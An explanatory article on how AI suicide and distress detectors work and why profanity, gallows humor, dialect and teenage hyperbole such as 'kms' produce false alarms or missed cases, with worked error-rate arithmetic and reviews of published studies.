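# Profanity, gallows humor and dialect as sources of error in AI distress detection

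## What a distress detector does and how its errors are counted

A distress detector is software that scores text for signs of suicide, self-harm or acute crisis. Chatbot companies run detectors on conversations, social platforms on posts, and schools on pupils' writing. When a score is high enough, the detector flags the text, which triggers a helpline message, a human review or an alert to a parent.

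A distress detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on someone who is not at risk. A false negative, or missed case, is a failure to flag someone who is. Either error may be more common for some speakers than for others, because people who feel the same way can express it differently. Some people swear in every other sentence or joke about death, and some of them are in real trouble. Others speak dialects that may hardly appear in the text engineers use to build detectors. The software may make more errors on these speakers, flagging them too often or too rarely depending on the kind of speech. A single group can also be subject to both errors.

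### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a keyword list. The software flags any text that contains a listed word or phrase, or counts the matches. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program of this type, maps words to psychological and social categories, and researchers applied it early on to English and Spanish depression forums. According to *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty editions of a conference on social media research, word lists made many psychological traits measurable at scale, but their validity depended on context. Anyone can read a keyword list, so its failures are easy to predict. For example, it may well flag "This homework is killing me," and it will miss a person who hints at suicide in unlisted words.

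A trained classifier replaces the list with examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a model to tell the two apart. The model never receives the policy. It learns whatever pattern best divides the examples, and because nobody wrote that pattern down, nobody can read it to find out how the classifier handles slang.

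The third kind is a prompted language model. A developer writes instructions about what counts as a sign of risk, and the model processes them with the text and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. Developers can change the instructions without retraining the model. This method is slower and costs more to run, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. For self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to select content that might be relevant and a larger reasoning model to review it.

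Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, ran a trained classifier and five prompted language models on the same 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people write about suicidal thoughts. Psychologists and trained assessors had rated each post from 0 to 6. The classifier, a support vector machine (an older statistical method), matched the human rating on 56% of posts. The language models matched it on 60% to 73%, and most of their mistakes were off by one level. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages matter less than the fact that every post came from a forum about suicide. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how either kind of detector would treat a gamer cursing at a lost match.

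### From score to response

Suppose a student types "I can't do this anymore" into a chatbot. A keyword detector checks whether the phrase is on its list, while a classifier scores the message. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free screening tool, describes separate scores between 0 and 1 for content that depicts or promotes self-harm, for the writer's own intent to self-harm and for instructions for self-harm, along with a true-or-false flag.

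A detector flags a message when its score is above a set threshold. If the student's message scores 0.4 for intent, it is flagged at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but also raises more false alarms, and no threshold avoids this tradeoff as long as the scores of people at risk overlap with those of people who are not. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the student is in danger. Whether such scores match real frequencies is a separate question, called calibration.

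A detector's accuracy also depends on how much text it scores at once. The same message is more likely to express distress if the ten before it were about a breakup and a week without sleep than if they were about a chemistry assignment. A detector that scores each message alone can't use that context.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small classifier over active conversations on its website, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer process for adults who have named a friend or relative whom the company may notify. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and the user is told that the contact may hear about it. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message without a transcript. OpenAI says this message "may not always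 reflect exactly what someone is experiencing."

The second stage, whether a person or a reasoning model, reviews only the conversations the first stage flagged. It can dismiss a false alarm before a relative hears of it, but it cannot catch distress that the first stage missed.

### What the label stands for

Researchers judge whether a flag is right or wrong by comparing it with a label, a record of which texts came from people at risk. They have used several kinds of label, and who counts as at risk depends on the kind used.

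Labels based on explicit statements in the text are the easiest to collect in bulk, usually by keyword search, but a search finds only what its terms describe. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), which collected posts this way, acknowledges that the method may miss implicit, coded or context-dependent disclosures. If those posts never enter the data, a classifier will not learn from them, and a test on the same data will not show the gap. The project also used language models for labeling. For its general mental health label, agreement between model and human had a kappa of 0.222, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

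A second kind of label is a clinician's rating, often on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) defines five levels of suicidal thinking: a wish to be dead (1), active but unspecific thoughts of suicide (2), thoughts that include a method (3), intent (4), and intent with a plan (5). A separate part of the scale records behavior, including preparations and actual, interrupted and aborted attempts. One of the three studies behind the scale followed 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide or had an attempt interrupted. Those who had reached the top two levels had higher odds of another attempt.

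But the C-SSRS is an interview, and raters who apply it to a post cannot ask the writer anything. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, the shortest version has two to six plain questions, and the answers determine which come next. The posts that Patil and colleagues used were all under 128 words, and a writer who mentions no plan may still have one. Their raters agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.82, but could still have been wrong about the people who wrote the posts.

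The label closest to the harm a detector is meant to prevent is a later suicide attempt that leads to hospital treatment, or a death. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that used this label, covering 35 million records. Most of the studies used health records rather than online text. The algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die, depending on the outcome and the study design, and the reviewers judged them too inaccurate for screening. Predicting these events is harder than spotting a statement of intent in a message, so the figures do not apply to chat detectors, but they do show that a detector that scores well on text labels may still predict later harm poorly.

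None of these labels is a diagnosis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a crisis, which is acute and time-sensitive, from a disorder, which clinicians define by a pattern of symptoms over time. It sorts single messages into crisis categories, but states that these are not a diagnostic system and that it claims no predictive validity. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) rates people's own reports of a diagnosis on social media as poor evidence of one. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) attributes weaknesses in classifiers that treat online traces as diagnoses partly to uncertainty about what the proxy signals measure and partly to skewed samples.

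The choice of label determines what counts as an error. Anthropic's classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios centered on suicide. If it shows the helpline banner to a novelist who is writing such a scenario and is not at risk, the flag is a false positive under the label "this person is at risk" but correct under the label "this conversation touches on suicide." With the second label, a company could report very few false positives while showing the banner to many people who are fine.

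### Error rates and the base rate

Three quantities describe a detector's mistakes, and each has a different denominator:

- False positive rate: false alarms divided by all the people who are *not* at risk.
- False negative rate: missed cases divided by all the people who *are* at risk.
- Precision: correct flags divided by all flags.

Papers often report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, and sensitivity, also called recall, which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

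Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong if few people are at risk. The share of people at risk is called the base rate, and it is tiny among the general users of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The table is for 100,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 150 people, are assumed to be at risk, and a detector that catches 90% of those 150. The two false positive rates in the table are invented.

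| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 150 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 135 | 135 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Precision | about 12% | about 6% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, about seven in eight flags are for people who are not at risk, and at 2% about fifteen in sixteen are. The quickest way to calculate this is with odds. The odds of risk before any flag are 150 to 99,850. A flag multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. At the 1% rate this is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, which gives odds of about 0.135 to 1, a probability of 12%. A multiplier of 90 is very generous by the standards of the field. Spittal and colleagues found pooled values between 6.5 and 9.9 for algorithms that predict later self-harm or suicide.

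OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers users whose text contains certain indicators, so it leaves out people at risk who write nothing explicit and includes some who are not at risk. The tools that produce it also make errors. If the correct count were 150 people per 100,000, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly add about 100 more. OpenAI gives no error rate for its estimate but warns that small differences in method can shift it considerably and that it may change materially.

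Suppose the two columns of the table are two speech communities of 100,000 people each, with the same share at risk and the same detector. The detector catches 90% of the people at risk in both, but ordinary talk sets it off 2% of the time in the second community and 1% in the first. The second community therefore gets 1,000 extra false alarms, and no more people are helped. Overall accuracy differs little, at 99% in the first community and 98% in the second, but accuracy is a poor guide here because software that never flagged anyone would score 99.85%. If the second community made up a tenth of all users, the false positive rate for everyone together would be 1.1%, which would be unlikely to look like a problem.

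Missed cases can also double without being noticed. If the detector catches 90% of people at risk in one community and 80% in another, it misses 15 people in the first and 30 in the second. With a false positive rate of 1% in both, precision is 12% in the first and 11% in the second, so someone who checked only precision would see almost no difference. Precision can also suggest a difference in error rates where there is none. A community with twice the base rate and the same error rates as the first would have a precision of 21%, only because more of its members are at risk.

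Detectors often score messages one by one, and a week of chat contains many messages. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a person who sends 50 has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Errors caused by a habit of speech probably aren't independent. Someone whose usual way of complaining triggers the detector will trigger it repeatedly, so the false alarms are concentrated among the same people.

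Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a prompted model from Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them, against screening tools from OpenAI and Nvidia. The main test set had 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 simulated non-crisis messages, and two clinicians checked the labels. Verily's filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's tool raised 1 false alarm but missed 523 crises, many of them because the test covered abuse, neglect and other subjects outside the tool's categories. Nvidia's tool missed 217 crises and raised 220 false alarms.

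Half of the messages in that test set were crisis messages. Spittal and colleagues warn that precision looks far better in such a sample than it can in a population where the outcome is rare. Nelson and colleagues corrected their own figures for this by assuming a base rate of 2%, which put precision at 72% for Verily's filter, 90% for OpenAI's tool and 6% for Nvidia's. OpenAI's tool, which had the highest precision, missed more than half of the crises. At a base rate of 0.15%, the error rates of Verily's filter would give a precision of about 16%. On a second set of messages, written by people, the filter's false positive rate rose from under 1% to 14%. With that false positive rate and the same 0.15% base rate, about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

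Tests of this size are also too small to reveal the gap between the two communities. Among 900 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 1% means 9 false alarms and a rate of 2% means 18, and the 95% confidence interval for Verily's false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 1.6%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 1% and 2% would require roughly 2,300 harmless messages from each community.

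### How a manner of speaking gets into the score

One cause of differing error rates between communities is a confound, a feature of speech that correlates with the distress label in the training data but is not itself a sign of distress. In two invented messages, "the bus was late again" and "the damn bus was late again," neither writer is in danger. Suppose a team trains a classifier on distress posts from a support forum where people swear freely, and on calm text from customer-service chats where hardly anyone does. "Damn" then appears mostly under the distress label, training gives the word some weight, and the second message scores higher than the first. One mild swear word will seldom push a message over a threshold by itself, but if a person swears in every message, each one needs less additional evidence to cross it.

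A confound can also lower a score. If "lol" appears almost only in training texts labeled safe, adding it to a sincere statement of despair may bring the score below the threshold for a flag. Keyword lists have no training data, but the list writer's assumptions about how distressed people talk can cause similar errors. A prompted model has learned associations from the text it was trained on, and a written policy may or may not override them.

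The test set from Nelson and colleagues guards against confounding by spelling, grammar and texting shorthand, but not by subject matter. Spelling and grammar errors appear in 57% of the crisis messages and 55% of the rest, and texting shorthand in 43% and 49%, so a detector could not use either feature to tell the two groups apart. But the harmless half deals with appointments, insurance, lab results, diet and similar health matters, while 91% of the crisis half consists of direct statements of risk. A detector that wrongly flagged every dark joke could still do very well on this test, because routine health messages rarely contain dark jokes.

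Swearing may also signal distress in some people or settings, and a team that removed it from the score there would miss people who need help. Only data can show whether this happens, and data on missed cases are hard to get. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 people at risk from each community, which at a base rate of 0.15% means screening more than 130,000 users per community. Missed cases are also harder to find than false alarms because they leave no flag for somebody to check. They come to light only if the person later tells someone or appears in a hospital or death record.

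## Profanity: when swearing signals distress and when it does not

Most of the reasons people swear have nothing to do with distress. A swear word can add emphasis ("That was a damn good film"), release pain or anger ("Damn, my toe!"), show affection between friends ("You lucky bastard") or insult someone ("Get out, you bastard"). The last two examples are hard to tell apart without knowing how the speakers get along.

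In *Why Swear?*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) measured how common each use of swearing is on Twitter. Seven annotators labeled the function of each swear word in 7,800 tweets by American users. About 30% of the words added emphasis, 25% expressed the writer's own emotion, 15% attacked someone and 5% marked membership of a group. Another 17% were just the writer's manner of speaking, and 8% were not vulgar, for example because they were part of a film title. The researchers left out cries of physical pain, which people rarely type.

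Knowing the function of a swear word is not enough to tell whether the writer is in distress. The emotion category covers delight as well as despair, and someone in despair can also swear for emphasis ("I'm so damn tired of this"). The annotators also often disagreed about a word's function. Where the majority decided that a word signaled group identity, 17% of the individual labels were for aggression. Holgate and colleagues attribute this to missing context about who the writer was and the relationships between the people involved. Detectors often lack that context too.

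### Who swears most

In a 2004 analysis that is the basis of the case study *Swearing in modern British English*, the linguists McEnery and Xiao counted "fuck" and its variants in the British National Corpus, a large collection of speech and writing. In the spoken part, men used the word 362 times per million words and women 136 times. The rate was 1,549 at ages 15 to 24, 75 at ages 35 to 44, and 19 above 60.

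The pattern by social class was less regular. The lowest of the corpus's four social grades had the highest rate, at 971 per million words, followed by skilled manual workers at 735. But speakers in the top grade swore four times as often (433) as those in the lower middle class (108). A few talkative people may explain some of this. Of the 302 uses in the top grade, 209 came from children under 15, and of the 260 in the lowest grade, 168 came from people aged 45 to 59.

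*Swearing in informal spoken English* (Love, 2021) compared how often 16 swear words occurred in casual British conversation in the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, using a balanced sample of 250 speakers from each period. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Speakers | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31.7 | 18.2 |
| Women | 13.6 | 10.8 |
| Working class | 40.5 | 11.8 |
| Middle class | 8.5 | 11.5 |
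| Students | 25.9 | 25.3 |

The gap in swearing between the working and middle classes almost disappeared. Love suspects that a small number of working-class speakers inflated the 1990s figure. Unlike most of the earlier speakers, the later ones knew they were being recorded, which may explain part of the overall fall. In both periods, people in their twenties swore the most.

The pattern is similar among American Twitter users. For *Expressively vulgar*, Cachola, Holgate and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,132 of them and measured the share of each person's tweets that contained a swear word. The share fell with age (a correlation of −0.23) and more weakly with education (−0.10) and income (−0.09). A correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. A detector that treated swearing as a warning sign would therefore produce extra false alarms mostly for young people.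 On the more recent evidence, class differences in swearing would have little effect on who was wrongly flagged.

### Swearing and suicide risk

Those false alarms might be worth accepting if people at risk swore much more than others, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Many of the studies use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose categories include swearing, anger and negative emotion.

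Among the 37,821 posts collected for *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), suicidal posts contained more swear words than the rest. The posts came from r/SuicideWatch and from forums on other subjects, including geopolitics, so part of the difference may reflect the forum rather than the writer's state of mind. *Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks* (2020) reports that in a set of Reddit posts from the University of Maryland, swear words made up 0.23% of the text in the lowest-risk group, and 0.33% and 0.40% in groups with higher risk labels. The largest difference from the lowest-risk group is fewer than two swear words per thousand words.

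Lao, Lane and Suominen (2022), in *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*, also used the Maryland data but found no reliable difference in swearing or anger between 671 users whom annotators had rated at risk and 195 rated at no risk. At-risk users wrote more in the first person singular (8.3% of words against 6.7% in the larger of two samples) and used more negations such as "not" and "never" (1.7% against 1.3%). They also scored higher on LIWC's measure of authenticity and lower on its measure of clout, which the researchers interpret as less social posturing. No other category differed reliably.

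The two results are compatible. Lao and colleagues dropped the control users who had never visited a mental health forum, so everyone they compared had posted on r/SuicideWatch. They also accepted a difference only if it held among both expert-rated and crowd-rated users after correction for multiple testing. A gap of one or two words per thousand could easily fail that test.

Findings on negative emotion more broadly are also mixed. According to the review *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, one study found that Reddit users with suicidal thoughts scored higher than average users on negative emotion, anxiety and sadness. *How did the Suicide Act and Speak Differently Online?* (2014) compared a suicide group on the Chinese microblog Sina Weibo with controls and found differences in 7 of 88 language features. Negative emotion words were among the seven, but no category for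 anger or swearing was. By contrast, *In an Absolute State* reports that negative emotion words were more common in anxiety and depression groups than in a suicidal group. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* found no difference in such words between suicidal and non-suicidal recordings, though the recordings averaged only 71 words.

Negative language seems to distinguish suicidal people from average users, but less clearly, if at all, from other people who are struggling. It might therefore help a detector somewhat on a general chatbot but hardly at all on a support forum.

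Even on a general chatbot, a swear word is weak evidence of distress. If we take the Maryland figures at face value, any given word is about 1.7 times as likely to be a swear word in the higher-risk group as in the lowest. One swear word would therefore raise the probability of risk from a base rate of 0.15% to about 0.26%. In Love's 2010s conversations, men swore 1.7 times as often as women, and in the older British corpus people aged 15 to 24 used "fuck" about 20 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. Speech and Reddit posts are not directly comparable, but these figures suggest that a swear word is at least as good a clue to the writer's age or sex as to suicide risk.

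The words around a swear word may be more informative than the swearing itself. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* compared genuine suicidal declarations on social media with false ones. In the genuine messages, swearing correlated moderately with common adjectives, many of which described how the writers felt about themselves or their lives. The correlation was weak in the false messages. This result is about which words occur together, so it doesn't show that people in danger swear more.

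### How swearing can raise a distress score

Some suicide detectors use anger or negativity as an input. The classifier in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* uses LIWC's anger category among many others, and the Reddit review describes a neural network that used negative affect, anger, anxiety and sadness. *Longitudinal Changes in Psychological States in Online Health Community Members* notes that researchers have used swear words directly to predict depression.

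Cachola and colleagues point out that swear words are common in the word lists behind sentiment and emotion scores. If such a list counts "damn" as negative, the six-word message "This damn song is so good" scores 17% for negative words. The same "damn" would add only half a percentage point in a 200-word post, so short messages are the most affected. Yet when Cachola and colleagues had annotators rate 6,791 tweets that contained swearing, only 57% were rated negative, with 27% neutral and 17% positive. Treating swearing as negative may also cause errors with jokes between friends and, in some emotion models, with African American English.

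Swearing can influence a prediction even if it does not itself distinguish people at risk. In the study by Lao and colleagues, the negative emotion score was among the features that contributed most to two of their three models. When they shuffled that score at random among users, the models became slightly worse at ranking at-risk users above the others. If swear words count toward that score, they also affect the prediction. Most of the models' errors were false alarms.

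A word's force also changes over time. *Corpus-pragmatic perspectives on the contemporary weakening of fuck* (Love and Stenstrom, 2023) studies British teenagers' conversations from the 1990s and the 2010s. A word list that gives "fuck" the weight it carried a generation ago will overstate the anger of teenagers who now use the word more lightly.

Newer classifiers use the whole sentence, which should help, but they still make mistakes with messages that contain swearing. In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-related Content on Twitter* (2021), Metzler, Baginski and colleagues trained such a model and applied it to about 7 million tweets. One of the largest peaks in its "suicidal" category came from 4,000 retweets of a sarcastic remark about another patient in rehab. The tweet contained a swear word, but it also mentioned suicide, so the swearing may not have contributed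 to the error.

Cachola and colleagues had people rate the sentiment of the same tweets with and without their swear words. They concluded that swearing mostly intensifies whatever sentiment is already there. About 5% of the tweets became unintelligible to most readers without the swear words. Deleting profanity before scoring a message is a poor way to reduce errors, because it can remove evidence of how strongly the person feels.

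### When a plea for help looks like abuse

Swearing could also cause missed cases if a platform runs an abuse filter alongside its distress detector. If the filter reacts to "damn" in the invented message "I hate this damn life, somebody help me," the writer may get a warning about conduct instead of a helpline number. If the platform deletes the message before the detector scores it, the detector's error rates will not include the missed case.

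A system that allows only one label per message can miss distress even when it correctly flags abuse. A frightened person may insult a moderator or a chatbot and still be in danger, and a single label cannot record both the abuse and the danger.

The size of this risk depends partly on how abuse filters treat harmless swearing, and the evidence on that is fairly reassuring. HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or a swear word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts the results for two trained language models and two commercial moderation services. All four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but did badly on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. Their accuracy on harmless uses of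 these slurs ranged from about 18% to 40%, and the commercial services did worst.

Sabadin and colleagues attribute the contrast to training data, which includes plenty of harmless sentences with swearing for emphasis but few with slurs used affectionately. If that is right, profanity in general does not confuse abuse filters. The message about a damn life would probably get through, while a gay teenager who used a reclaimed slur when asking for help would be more likely to set off the filter.

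The result may not hold for a distress classifier if its calm training examples contain hardly any swearing. But HateCheck shows that a model can learn the distinction from suitable data, so the weakness is not inherent in classifiers.

Newer guard models, which are language models built to screen requests to chatbots, still react to surface features. Sabadin and colleagues ran three of them on 973 harmless English sentences from HateCheck that resemble hate speech. These include sentences with profanity, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hateful remarks. The small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 41% of the sentences, the larger version 26% and a model called PolyGuard 61%. A simple word list flagged 53%. The guard models missed between 1% and 15% of hate expressed without slurs or swearing, while the word list missed 61%.

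These totals do not separate plain profanity from the rest, so they cannot be used to judge whether guard models handle it as well as the 2021 models did. For reclaimed slurs alone, the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of harmless uses, a smaller share than the 2021 models got wrong. The comparison is loose because guard models apply a broad safety policy and were not designed to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, and they acknowledge an interest in the view that current moderation relies too much on vocabulary.

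## Exaggerated talk of suicide among young people

Young people exaggerate using the same words a distress detector searches for, whereas swear words are at best indirect evidence of distress. A common hyperbole in text messages is "kms," short for "kill myself." English speakers have long claimed to be dying of shame or boredom, and "kms" is a shorter form of the same exaggeration. A teenager may type it after sending someone the wrong emoji, or while waiting for a slow website to load. A keyword list can only flag every use of "kms" or none of them.

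### Private messages from 151 young people

Most earlier research on this kind of language used public posts. Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024), in *I’m gonna KMS*, read private Instagram messages that young people in the United States had donated to research. The 195 donors were English speakers aged 13 to 21. To take part, each needed at least two conversations that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe.

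The team searched 32,055 conversations for words such as "die," "kill" and "kms," and added those that participants or research assistants had already marked as involving self-injury. Of the resulting 5,001 conversations, only 1,224, from 151 people, referred to suicide or self-harm, even jokingly. The other three-quarters or so were unrelated. For example, somebody had cut open a package, or the search had found "die" inside "buddies."

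A conversation could run for years, so the researchers divided the 1,224 into 2,019 sub-conversations, each covering one discussion of suicide or self-harm from start to finish.

| Content | Sub-conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | 1,209 | 60% |
| General discussion, such as prevention campaigns or TV shows | 158 | 8% |
| Direct jokes about killing or harming oneself | 50 | 2% |
| Personal: imminent risk | 203 | 10% |
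| Personal: bullying, threats and blackmail | 140 | 7% |
| Personal: checking on someone | 43 | 2% |
| Personal: past experiences | 74 | 4% |
| Other people's experiences | 142 | 7% |

Exaggeration, jokes and general discussion made up 70% of the total, and personal experience 23%. Young people exaggerated most often out of frustration (373 sub-conversations), followed by crushes, dislikes and other social matters (270) and school or work (228). Another 180 sub-conversations were reactions to videos, memes or songs, and 68 expressed joy. Some of the young people knew how they sounded; friends teased each other for saying "kill myself" about everything, and one 18-year-old explained that wanting to die in the morning was not a statement of intent.

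The boundary between the categories is a matter of judgment. The blackmail category includes a 15-year-old who threatened "kms" to get homework answers, which another reader might well have called hyperbole. Two coders agreed fairly well on which conversations were relevant (a kappa of 0.76), but the team did not calculate agreement on the categories. The participants themselves had marked only 12 conversations as self-injury. Ali and colleagues suggest that young people find such talk more ordinary than adults think.

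For a detector, the counts per person matter more than the counts per conversation. Of the 151 participants, 40 had only casual content in their messages, 13 had only serious content and 98 had both, so 71% of those with casual content also had serious content. Moderators, parents or software that stopped paying attention to people because they habitually say "kms" would be ignoring a group in which serious conversations were common.

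The 71% is not an estimate of the share of joking teenagers who are in danger. Some of the serious content came from the participant's friends or was about a third person, and the project had recruited people with unsafe conversations. Someone who donated 80 conversations also had more chances to show both joking and serious talk than someone who donated one.

### Training a classifier to tell the difference

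Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained several classifiers on the same messages. The best was DistilBERT, a language model that is small and old by current standards. It distinguished messages containing self-harm or suicide language from other messages with 99% accuracy. But that task counts "this homework is killing me" as self-harm language, so the 99% measures how well the model detects the topic, not risk. Accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers removed the telltale keywords.

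The harder task was to sort the language into three classes: "self" for personal disclosures, "other" for talk about someone else's experiences, and "hyperbole." Accuracy was 89% when the model scored one message and 91% when it scored the whole sub-conversation, typically 15 to 20 messages. The share of each class that the model recognized changed more than overall accuracy did.

| Class | From one message | From the sub-conversation |
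|---|---|---|
| Self | 73% | 79% |
| Other | 78% | 95% |
| Hyperbole | 97% | 94% |

Context helped most with talk about other people. It also reduced the share of missed disclosures from 27% to 21%, but it doubled the share of hyperbole that the model misclassified, from 3% to 6%.

Qadir and colleagues list 83 errors by type. In 39 of them, almost half, the model labeled a real disclosure as hyperbole. In 15, it labeled hyperbole as a disclosure. The model also labeled 15 conversations about others as hyperbole and 5 as disclosures, and it labeled 7 disclosures and 2 cases of hyperbole as talk about others. The researchers attribute the missed disclosures to how often young people exaggerate in casual talk, which makes a sincere statement look like a joke.

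The raw counts understate the imbalance, because the data contained far more hyperbole than disclosure. From a single message, the model missed 27% of disclosures and misjudged 3% of hyperbole. The paper's text gives 1,262 sub-conversations for disclosure and 498 for hyperbole, but its table of class sizes reverses these numbers. The table must be right, since it fits the counts from Ali and colleagues.

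Whether missed disclosures or false alarms are more common depends on how often people exaggerate. At the error rates for single messages, missed disclosures outnumber false alarms until hyperbole is about nine times as common as disclosure. At the rates for whole sub-conversations, that threshold falls to about 3.5 times. Hyperbole was only 2.5 times as common as disclosure in this data. The ratio is probably much higher among teenagers who were not selected for unsafe conversations, and false alarms may well be the more common error among them.

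Accuracy on new teenagers would probably also be lower than these figures. Qadir and colleagues enlarged their data from 2,019 to 4,106 sub-conversations by generating rewordings of existing messages. They describe their test set as fully held out, but 83 errors at about 90% accuracy imply a test set of roughly 800, which is a fifth of the enlarged data rather than of the original. If the test set did include rewordings, versions of the same exchange may have appeared in both training and testing.

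Some of the cues the classifiers used look like confounds. Words for place and time helped predict hyperbole, and the paper's example is athletes complaining about running "suicides", a sprint drill, on a track in the heat. Software that associates tracks and hills with joking is detecting school sports, and it could wrongly discount a runner who is in trouble.

Toxicity scores also differed between the classes, and were higher in joking and exaggerated messages than in disclosures, so coarse language would be a poor warning sign for a detector. Treating it as a sign of joking would be no safer, because toxicity correlated positively (0.41) with a score for empathy, which was highest in disclosures. One message, in which a young person described an ex-partner's abuse and quoted the insults, scored high on both, and a filter that dismissed toxic messages as banter would have missed it.

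Qadir and colleagues also report that male participants' messages contained more hyperbole than chance would predict, and nonbinary participants' messages more disclosures. If this held generally, the same detector would tend to produce more false alarms for boys and miss more cases among nonbinary young people. The evidence is thin, though, because only 30 participants were male and 14 were nonbinary or did not state a gender. The statistical test also treated every sub-conversation as independent, although one participant contributed 84 conversations, so a few talkative people could have produced the pattern.

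### What a friend's reply adds

In one exchange, the model labeled a statement of suicidal intent as hyperbole when it scored the message alone. It correctly labeled the message as a disclosure when given the rest of the sub-conversation, which included a friend's plea not to do it. In another exchange, a remark about a cut looked like self-harm until the surrounding messages, including a long "HAHAHAHAHA," showed that the friends were playing around. A third exchange, about grief over a death, looked like a personal disclosure until the context showed that both people were talking about somebody else.

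Replies are so informative probably because a friend usually knows how the writer normally talks and what happened that week, and the reply reflects some of that knowledge. In the messages that Ali and colleagues read, a girl typed "kms" over an embarrassing mistake, and her friend responded to the embarrassment by saying that the other person didn't care. Complaints about exams and long shifts drew more complaints, and friends often ignored jokes about suicide. Disclosures drew sympathy, pleas to stop, and sometimes advice to talk to a parent or therapist.

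Friends can also misjudge what a writer means. Ali and colleagues warn that dark humor may leave peers unsure, so that nobody offers support when it is needed. Laughter is weaker evidence than a worried reply, because people in real pain also make jokes.

A conversation with a chatbot includes no replies from friends, only the chatbot's own, which depend on how it has already interpreted the message. If it treats "kms" as a joke and jokes back, its reply will look like confirmation to a detector that scores the whole exchange, but it adds no new information about what the user meant. The user's earlier messages still help, as does any record of how that user usually complains. A chatbot can also ask what the user meant, but the user may have reasons to hide the truth. Several young people in the Instagram data were hiding self-harm from their parents.

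### Language models on exaggeration and intent

Researchers were trying to separate literal from figurative talk of suicide before large language models became common. Metzler and colleagues trained a classifier to separate tweets about actual suicide from tweets that used the word in a joke, a metaphor or a band name. It was right about 88% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 for tweets about actual suicide and 0.74 for the rest. In a finer classification, F1 was only 0.55 for personal accounts of suicidal thoughts and attempts, the category that matters most for distress detection.

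*Just a Scratch* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open language models on 5,206 posts. Most came from Reddit forums about mental health and self-harm, and ChatGPT generated 1,000. Annotators marked which phrases were casual mentions and which showed serious intent. Given only instructions, the models detected self-harm posts with an F1 between 0.72 and 0.76. A few worked examples raised this to about 0.79. The best result, 0.88, came from training a model on the posts together with a guide to the meanings of 100 emojis.

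The posts separated casual from serious mentions more cleanly than real talk does. Every harmless post contained a casual mention, but only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts did. A model could therefore do well by treating any casual mention as proof that the writer is safe. The 98 participants with both kinds of content are evidence against that inference. The emojis were also clearly divided, with one appearing 706 times with casual mentions and twice with serious ones. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that sarcastic emojis were rare in their data and may be more common elsewhere.

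Commercial test sets may lack examples of exaggerated talk of suicide. Nelson and colleagues included slang or masked language in 8.6% of their crisis messages, but used it to express real risk.

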